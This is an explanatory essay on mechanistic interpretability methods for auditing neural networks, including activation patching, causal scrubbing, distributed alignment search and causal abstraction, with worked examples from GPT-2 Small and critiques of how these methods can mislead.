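Written reasoning and transcripts can leave out the cause of a model's behaviour, so an auditor who has the model's weights may prefer to intervene on its computation. Researchers have developed methods for this mostly on small tasks with obvious answers. A popular task is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

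GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total at each word, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the total at the final word ("to") determines a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report an average difference of about 3.5 on such sentences, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

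In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a small set of heads. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the repeated name's position in the opening clause. "Name-mover" heads in later layers use that signal to find the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation overwrites a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average over many sentences, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, the head contributed 1.0 to that difference, at least when measured with that replacement value.

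This doesn't reveal what the head contributed. The head might track which name is repeated, or merely that the next word should be a name. Activation patching can separate these possibilities by comparing two sentences that differ in only one respect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes the experiment as two prompts and three runs. For the sentence above, they could be:

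1. Run the original ("clean") sentence and save the activations.
2. Run a "corrupted" sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer should be "John".
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered value.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

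recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 2.1 in the patched run. The recovery is (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8.

A patch can score well by damaging the network. If the damage left the model unable to favour either name, the logit difference would be 0 and the recovery 0.5, even though the patch had not restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend also checking each name's score separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

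Software can repeat the third run for every head without knowing anything about the task. A person usually chooses the measure and the pair of sentences, and the choice of corrupted sentence determines which heads the search can find:

| Corrupted sentence | What differs from the clean sentence |
|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The answer and its position |
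| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The answer but not its position |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | Whether any name is repeated |

With the second sentence, a head that signals only position has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. An auditor who used only that sentence could wrongly conclude that the heads in layers 7 and 8 play little part.

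### What a high recovery score shows

A high score shows that the patched activations are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, with everything else left as it was in the corrupted run. To test whether the model needs them, the auditor reverses the patch, copying corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose a later component produces the right answer either only when A and B are both intact, or when at least one of them is:

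| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | No effect | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | No effect |

A search for individually sufficient components misses A and B if the answer needs both, and a search for individually necessary components misses them if either is enough.

A high score also doesn't show that the restored component computed most of the result itself. A late component in the clean run receives clean information from earlier components, so copying its output also carries over what they computed. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee estimated a recovery of 0.964 from restoring three name-mover heads and 0.972 from restoring a 13-head circuit. The other ten heads can still be important despite this small difference, because the name-movers rely on the position signal from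 earlier layers. An auditor can investigate such connections by path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

A set of heads may score highly even if some of them contribute nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes separate statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts.

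### Causal scrubbing

Patching one component at a time can confirm parts of an explanation without testing the whole. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a stricter procedure. The auditor writes the full hypothesis as a small graph of computations and matches each computation to a part of the network. Under this hypothesis, everything outside the graph is irrelevant to the behaviour.

In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D checks whether either is true. The third number and component C don't matter. If this is right, several replacements should be harmless:

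- When the network processes (5, 6, 7), A can take its value from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both.
- C can take its value from a run on any input at all.
- The second and third numbers that feed into A can also come from any input, because A supposedly uses only the first.

The software starts at the output and works backwards, choosing a random permitted replacement at every step. One run can therefore mix activations from many inputs. The auditor compares the network's average performance over many such runs with its normal performance. A large drop means the replacements destroyed something the network uses, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

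For the Mary and John sentence, suppose an expert claims that the heads in layers 7 and 8 transmit only the position of the repeated name. The software could replace the heads' output with their output from any sentence where the repeated name is in the same position, whatever the names are. If performance fell, the heads must also transmit something else that the model uses. A high recovery score from patching those heads would not have revealed this, because the patch copies everything they transmit.

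A vague hypothesis passes the test more easily because it permits fewer replacements. Redwood Research suggests starting with broad claims and making them more specific while watching the score. The test also checks only whether the hypothesis groups inputs correctly, so the software would have made exactly the same replacements if the expert had claimed that A checks whether the first number is 3 or less, and had adjusted D to match. Redwood Research accepts that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

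Causal scrubbing also requires far more expert work than patching, because the expert has to propose the complete algorithm. Redwood Research demonstrated the method on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, and on part of the behaviour of a two-layer language model.

### The choice of replacement value

An ablation's result can depend on what replaces the original activation. Suppose a head adds the same amount to the residual stream on every sentence. Setting its output to zero might disrupt later layers that rely on that constant, which would make the head look important. Substituting its output from another sentence would change nothing. Both results are correct, because later layers rely on the head's output even though it carries no information about the sentence.

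Redwood Research argues that explanations usually make claims about information, so it replaces activations with ones from other inputs. Replacing them with averages instead can mislead. If a head outputs +2 when the repeated name comes first and −2 when it comes second, the head's average output is 0, a value it may never produce.

Another method creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in the study that introduced the method, so the results depend heavily on an arbitrary noise level. In most cases, they recommend patching between two real sentences instead. This avoids having to choose a noise level but makes the result specific to the chosen pair, so they also advise trying several pairs.

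### Components that compensate

Some networks partly compensate for an ablation. When researchers ablate a name-mover head in GPT-2 Small, backup heads that normally contribute little start copying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 2.0 to the logit difference would appear to contribute only 0.6.

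They reply that 0.6 is still large enough to notice. That reassures an auditor who only wants to find the important heads, but is less reassuring for one who wants to rank them. A head that contributes 1.0 and has no backup would wrongly appear more important than the one that contributes 2.0. Aditya and Gerson found a similar problem with motives, where removing one had little effect while another could take its place.

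The obvious remedy is to ablate several heads together. To choose them, an auditor needs some idea of which heads compensate for one another, because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

A proposed circuit might appear to recover the model's full performance even if it omits half of the helpful heads, because it also omits the heads that work against the right answer. Comparing the circuit's entire output distribution with the model's would penalise errors in both directions, but would also register changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this problem as unsolved.

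### Internal states that never occur naturally

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this is hard to avoid when copying individual activations. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Such copying eventually produces a state outside the natural range for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the units' axes.

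Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if the next layer's weights cancel the unnatural part, so that it doesn't affect the output. But an unnatural state can also produce the expected output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Whether the shift matters depends on the claim being tested, and Grant and colleagues stress that their measurements don't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

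Karvonen and Marks's edit to hiring models might have created such states, because it held activations midway between the male and female averages. The edit still works as a repair, since it narrowed the gaps in interview rates, but the narrower gaps are weaker evidence of how the unedited models used the gender direction.

Grant and colleagues propose a training objective that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, which they describe as an initial step. A simpler precaution is to flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, measures how far each patched activation lies from that component's average, allowing for its normal variation:

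D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, μ is the average and Σ describes how the natural activations vary together. By default, the library flags values above 2 and labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference.

This threshold seems too low for activations made up of many numbers. If the natural activations of a 64-number head follow a bell curve, a typical one has a D of about 8, so the formula as written would flag nearly everything. The "pernicious" label is only a warning, since an unusual patch can still identify the cause correctly.

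### Patching a direction that the network does not use

The strongest evidence that patching can mislead comes from Makelov and colleagues, who studied patches along a single direction in a layer's activations. They illustrate the problem with a network that simply copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

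The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the input's value to the output. Copying the third unit's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 therefore changes the output from 1 to 5.

Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the state in the run with input 1 from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The runs differ along this direction only because the disconnected unit differs, but the patch transfers half of that difference to the dormant unit. Judged by the output alone, this direction explains the network as well as the third unit does, but it has no influence on the output without the patch.

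Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used a search method to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP whose patch made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places in the opening clause. The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from everything later. They then ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8, where earlier work had located the position signal. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

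| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Reductions above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the main name-mover heads don't read that part. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful search is poor evidence that the model normally uses that layer for the task.

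### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, object to calling these results illusions. They think finding such directions reveals how networks spread information across units.

They argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine explanation fail. In the three-unit network, they split the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the connected part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

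But that figure depends on the length of the connected part. If that part is rescaled to length 1 before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output reaches 5 and the genuine explanation passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the objection. The example doesn't show that the check works either, because the misleading direction also gives an output of 5 after rescaling, since a network with only one output has only one connected direction to find.

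Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The patch to the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. They also show that the percentage reduction can exaggerate the effect of a patch. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50% even though the answer stays the same.

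Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a task, so one that accounts for nearly half of the model's preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. On an average sentence, a 46.7% reduction would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. This effect is substantial, so the patch did more than exploit a quirk of the measure.

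Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might encode nothing more general than "give this answer". The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on sentences about names, where the test used new names, objects and sentence patterns.

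The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches to the residual stream produced the intended answer about 70% of the time, and patches to the MLP about 4%. An audit is mainly concerned with what the network does when nobody intervenes. The full MLP patch is the best evidence on that because it gives the layer values that a real sentence produced. This patch didn't move the answer in the expected direction. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require.

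In *Position*, Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind causal claims based on activation patching: the chosen components cover every causal path, the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section setting out its assumptions. They selected the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is.

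### How many runs an auditor needs

Even a well-designed patch has different effects on different sentences, so an average over a limited sample is uncertain. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, calculates how uncertain. By the simple bound given earlier, n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs. This covers one head, chosen in advance. An auditor who scanned all 144 heads with separate 95% intervals could expect up to seven of the intervals to miss the true value, and the most impressive head might be one of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error, δ, among the 144 heads:

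n = ln(2 × 144/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 8.659 / 0.005 ≈ 1,732 runs

That is 1,732 runs for each head, or 249,408 in total. The auditor can then be 95% confident that all 144 intervals are correct at once, including the one for the best-looking head.

An auditor who checks the results repeatedly needs a confidence sequence instead. The simplest version divides the 5% error among all possible checks, giving about 3% to the first, a quarter of that to the second, a ninth of that first share to the third and so on. This widens the margin after 738 runs from 0.05 to 0.109, and narrowing it to 0.05 takes 4,172 runs.

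Asiaee's preferred version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average recovery could be as low as 0.90, the software starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that the scores will be higher. After each run it multiplies its money by

1 + λ × (score − 0.90)

where λ is the size of the bet, at most 0.5. If the true average were 0.90, the bettor would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the average is higher. If every score were 0.97 and every bet the maximum, the money would grow by 3.5% per run and pass 20 after 88 runs. Scores that vary little make this method efficient, whereas the simpler bound always allows for the worst possible variation.

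The saving is large for the circuits in GPT-2 Small. All the figures in this table allow for repeated checking, with a limit of 2,000 runs:

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Runs to certify at least 0.90 (betting) | Runs to certify at least 0.90 (simpler bound) | Runs to certify at least 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | More than 2,000 | 840 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
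| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

Certification makes the estimates trustworthy but gives no basis for choosing between the explanations, since the 3-head and 13-head circuits both pass. Asiaee presents the method as a solution to estimation, not identification. The guarantees also require recovery scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts lower scores as 0 and higher ones as 1. This can raise the average score of an inconsistent circuit. If a patch scored −0.4 on half the sentences and 0.4 on the other half, its average would rise from 0 to 0.2.

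### Which interventions the score covers

A certified score also applies only to the chosen distribution of interventions, as Asiaee's earlier comparison of a network with a pruned version of itself showed. The network was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Its second hidden layer has 512 units, and the pruned version was one of several reduced networks that kept 256 of them. In each test, the software ran two images through both networks and copied some of the retained units' values from one run into the other, making the same swap in each network (an interchange intervention). The swap rate is the chance that each retained unit's value is copied, so a rate of 0.1 changes about 26 units and a rate of 0.5 changes about 128.

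| How the reduced network was made | Agreement at swap rate 0.1 | Runs to certify at least 0.90 (betting) | Agreement at swap rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using fitted formulas | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

At a swap rate of 0.5, Asiaee could not certify any of the reduced networks at 0.90. In a separate comparison at that rate, one measure of agreement gave 0.674 and another gave 0.578. The choice of measure made no detectable difference at rates up to 0.2.

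At the higher swap rate, a layer takes half its retained values from one image and half from another, which may put it in a state that no image would produce. Some of the disagreement may therefore concern situations that never arise, so the higher rate is not necessarily the more rigorous test. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

An auditor looking for failures may want to concentrate on the interventions most likely to cause them. This would normally bias the average, so Asiaee keeps drawing a share of the tests from the original distribution and gives less weight to interventions that the search over-represents. For example, if an intervention should make up 1% of the tests but the targeted search makes it 10%, each of its results counts a tenth as much.

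The evidence that this saves time is mixed. In one comparison, the task was to show that a reduced network's agreement, which was about 0.55, was below 0.70. A search that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 runs, compared with 201 for a fixed search rule and 88 for random sampling. It needed fewer runs than random sampling in three of five repetitions. When the task was to certify a network with agreement just above 0.90, it needed a median of 3,800 runs, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying good explanations, but five repetitions are too few to show that it is better than random sampling even for finding failures.

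## Testing an expert's proposed algorithm against the network

Activation patching can show that part of a network matters without showing what that part computes. An expert with a particular algorithm in mind can go further and predict the exact output each patch should produce. The expert writes the algorithm as a small causal model, matches its variables to places in the network, and makes corresponding changes to both. If the outputs always agree, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. These changes should usually alter the answer, unlike the replacements in causal scrubbing, which should do no damage, and the small model has to predict the new answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a common language for research on networks' internals. Scientists have also used the theory to study weather patterns and human brains.

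### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an expert thinks it adds the first two before adding the third:

S = x₁ + x₂, Y = S + x₃

The expert believes that a group of activations, the site, holds S. To test this, the auditor runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 9), then repeats the base run with the site's activations copied from the source run. The matching intervention on the small model sets S to 4 + 5 = 9, so it predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. If the site instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the network will output 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. If the site has no influence, the output will stay at 6.

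One swap is not enough, because a site that held only the third number would also give 12 (1 + 2 + 9). A second swap, with (2, 5, 10) as the source, separates the possibilities. It gives 10 if the site holds the sum of the first two numbers, 13 if it holds only the third, and 16 if it holds the sum of the last two.

### The state map and the intervention map

Comparing the network with the small model requires two translations. The state map, τ, turns the network's activations into values for the small model's variables. The intervention map, ω, turns a change to the network into a change to the small model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as

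τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the small model and i is an intervention on the network. The left side runs the altered network and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention and then runs the small model with it. The two sides must be equal for every intervention that ω covers. In the example, i copies the source's activations into the site, and ω(i) sets S to 9.

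The state map usually discards detail. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that receives two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or neither does. The small model checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the network, two hidden units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ for a pair (x₁, x₂), replacing negative results with 0. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the units hold (0, 0) for a matching pair and either (1, 0) or (0, 1) for a mismatched one. The state map translates (0, 0) as "same" and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as "different".

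### Scoring a proposed algorithm

Few small models match a large network exactly, so auditors run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps where the network gives the output the small model predicts / all swaps

If the outputs match in 780 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.78. Because the IIA is an average, Asiaee's confidence intervals apply to it.

The score needs a baseline. When the base and the source have the same value for the variable, the small model predicts no change, so a site with no influence passes the test. This happens often when the answer is only yes or no, and such a site can easily score 50%.

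A higher score does not always mean a better explanation either. Suppose the network mistakes one particular mismatched pair for a matching one. Adding a special rule for that pair to the small model would raise its score. But Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler model, without the rule, may explain more, because it lets us attribute the network's wrong answer to its misrepresenting the pair.

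### Searching for where a variable is stored

Networks often spread a variable across many units that also carry other information. Suppose two units in the adding network hold these values:

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8x₃, h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6x₃

The rest of the network computes the answer as −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + x₃. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 5, 10), the small model predicts 10. Copying only the first unit from the source gives 6.64, and copying only the second gives 16.36. But the combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S. If the auditor changes that combination from 3 to its source value of 7 and keeps the perpendicular combination fixed, the units become 1.8 and 7.4, and the output is 10.

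Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically. Researchers introduced it in 2023, and it works as follows:

1. The expert chooses a layer, a word position and the number of dimensions that the variable should occupy.
2. The software runs the network on a base and a source, and rotates both sets of activations with the same adjustable rotation.
3. It copies the chosen number of rotated coordinates from the source into the base, reverses the rotation and lets the network finish.
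4. It compares the output with the small model's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network and the small model stay fixed.
5. After many repetitions, it measures the IIA on pairs that it did not use for training.

In the original work on the two pairs of objects, the search found no groups of individual units that matched the small model's variables, but rotating a hidden layer revealed the variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the method mostly ignores the state map and judges a rotation by the final output alone. A successful search therefore finds a place where swaps have the predicted effect, but it doesn't directly check what value the network holds there.

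Later in 2023, a study of Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, extended the method to larger models. The task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers. A small causal model for this might check the lower limit and the upper limit separately, then combine the results. The study introduced boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions a variable needs as well as their directions. This saved the expert one decision but left most of the others:

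| What the test needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| The task and the inputs | Expert |
| The variables and the equations connecting them | Expert |
| The kind of map allowed, such as rotations | Expert |
| The layers and word positions to try | Expert, or software that tries many |
| The number of dimensions for each variable | Expert in DAS, software in boundless DAS |
| The directions that hold each variable | Software |

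DAS can't find the right algorithm if the expert never thinks of it. A low score might mean that the expert's algorithm is wrong, that the expert chose the wrong layer, or that the network stores the variable in a way no rotation can isolate.

### Separating the inputs an algorithm explains

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that the small model fails occasionally on all kinds of input, or that it is right about some kinds and wrong about others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, present a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and choose a candidate site, using DAS or ordinary patching. They test pairs of inputs in both directions and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. The software searches for a large group of inputs, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. It builds each bucket one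 input at a time, starting from well-connected inputs, and puts the remaining inputs in a final bucket.

The last step is to train a classifier that predicts which bucket a new input belongs to. It can use labels written by a person or features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the classifier predicts accurately on new inputs, the split is probably not an accident of the sample.

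Li and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The well-explained bucket mainly held questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the fourth to ninth mostly fell in the other bucket. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only position, and 98% on those selected by one that used the autoencoder's features.

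An earlier study found the same pattern by examining each position by hand. An auditor can therefore rely on the explanation for some questions and look for another mechanism behind the rest.

In a less convincing experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language spoken in a city, using a search method that also tries to leave other facts about the city unchanged. The IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within one bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking cities. They interpret this to mean that the representation is faithful within a few languages but fails between them. But copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should leave the model's answer unchanged, so a site with no influence on the answer would score just as well. The high scores are therefore poor evidence that the site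 holds the language, even for those cities.

### Recovering an algorithm by repeated splitting

Li and colleagues also used buckets to improve a hypothesis. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to read six symbols and evaluate the formula

answer = (A and B) or C

A, B and C each compare two of the symbols. For example, C is true if the second and fourth are the same. The model was trained only on the symbols and the answers, and reached 99.7% accuracy. It could have learned this formula or another that always gives the same answer, (A or C) and (B or C).

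The first causal model tested had only one variable, the answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a site in layer 7 where swaps had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. Among the inputs this model explained well, "A and B" was nearly always false, and when it is false, the answer equals C. This suggested that the site held C and not the whole answer.

That would explain the middling score. Suppose "A and B" is true and C is false in the source, so the source's answer is true. Copying C into a base where "A and B" is false gives the answer false, but the small model predicts true. If the site held only C, and A, B and C were independent and each true half the time, the expected IIA would be about 0.81, close to the score they found.

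They then added "A and B" to the small model as a separate variable. DAS found one site that matched it almost perfectly and another, in layer 5, that matched it partly. Splitting the inputs again at the layer 5 site separated them by whether A was true. The final hypothesis was that the network works out A and B, combines them, and then combines the result with C. Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses the first formula rather than its equivalent.

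Li and colleagues describe this as recovering a hypothesis from scratch, but people still chose the task, knew the formula and described the buckets using labels for A, B and C. In a real audit, somebody would have to recognise what the inputs in a bucket had in common. The reported searches cover A, B, C and "A and B", but not "A or C" or "B or C", so the rival formula was not tested equally. Li and colleagues accept that the method depends on how people define the task and that they mostly tested hypotheses with one variable.

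The first split also has the same weakness as the language experiment. In its other bucket, "A and B" is always true, so the answer is true whatever C is. The small model predicts "true" for every swap within that bucket, so even a site with no influence on the answer would pass. The split is still informative because swaps between the buckets fail.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

A more fundamental objection is that a flexible enough map can make a false algorithm fit. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit for comparing two pairs. The circuit checks whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. But the result for the second pair follows from the final answer and the result for the first, so a map can present the circuit as if it had made both checks. To set the missing check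 to "different", the auditor has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions, there is a map under which the network matches the algorithm on every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. This is true of finite texts and digital images.
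2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly.

For example, a network that has memorised the answer to every sum of three numbers never computes S, but by the second assumption its activations still identify the input. A flexible map can work out S from them, put it in one coordinate and keep the rest of the information in others. After a swap, the map finds S = 9 from the source and x₃ = 3 from the base, and does the addition itself to get 12. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 12, and the map can supply them. An equally flexible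 map could make the same network appear to add the last two numbers first.

The second and third assumptions are the most open to dispute. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual type of language model, before they are trained. The proof assumes that activations have unlimited precision, but real computers round numbers. The third can fail in theory because a language model's final layer can produce only certain outputs, though Sutter and colleagues argue that this seldom matters in practice.

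### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that software can find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with three kinds of map. The simplest assigned individual units to variables. The second used rotations and similar linear maps. The third used a reversible neural network, which could learn much more complicated relationships.

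The first network tested had three layers and compared two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the small model that checks both pairs fitted the early layers well but fitted the third much worse. This looked like evidence about where the network made the checks. With the more flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also scored above 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

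They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening clause. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Flexible maps still fitted the algorithm to untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100%, and to the two smaller models after training, although less accurately. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

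An untrained network can't have learned the algorithm, so the perfect scores must come from what the map learned. This is a strong reason not to rely on a high IIA from a flexible map. A simple control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores just as high, the original score isn't evidence of what training produced.

### Does the explanation work on new inputs?

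Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments in philosophy that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives us control over the network's output. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested situations.

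For example, suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If they do this by checking each pair and comparing the results, they should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided they can tell the arrows apart. If the map between the network and the algorithm makes the comparisons itself, there is no reason to expect the network to generalize in this way.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. They trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and its IIA was low on sentences with different names. In their main experiments, the maps did work on new examples of the kind used in training. An auditor therefore needs to test on a different kind of input, because ordinary held-out examples may not expose the problem.

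Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that offers the kind of evidence their reply needs. Huang and colleagues used linear maps and found that locating a task's variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of the task. In the price task, for example, the currency might change to Turkish lira.

The reply is weaker where it claims that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the required maps, even with multilayer reversible networks. That was true of one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. The maps for the other two algorithms they tested on that task reached nearly perfect scores.

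### How much to restrict the map

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps scored close to perfect only after the model was trained, and their scores improved roughly as the model's performance did. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

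Allowing only linear maps could also make the test miss real variables. Researchers have found small networks that store sequences in a way no linear map can separate. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored like this in a pretrained large language model, though that may be partly because of where people have looked. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma, because a strict map may miss the right algorithm and a loose one may fit a wrong one, and they offer no general rule for choosing.

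In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that each concept already has its own block of coordinates. They show that any reversible change within a block, followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates, preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks, and that any other change breaks at least one. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1 and hold separate concepts, and somebody replaces X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 only when X₁ and X₂ differ. Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying X₂ into Y₁, so an auditor can no longer set the first concept by giving one coordinate a fixed value. The theorem helps an auditor compare two encodings of the same concepts, but not check whether a search such as DAS found the right blocks.

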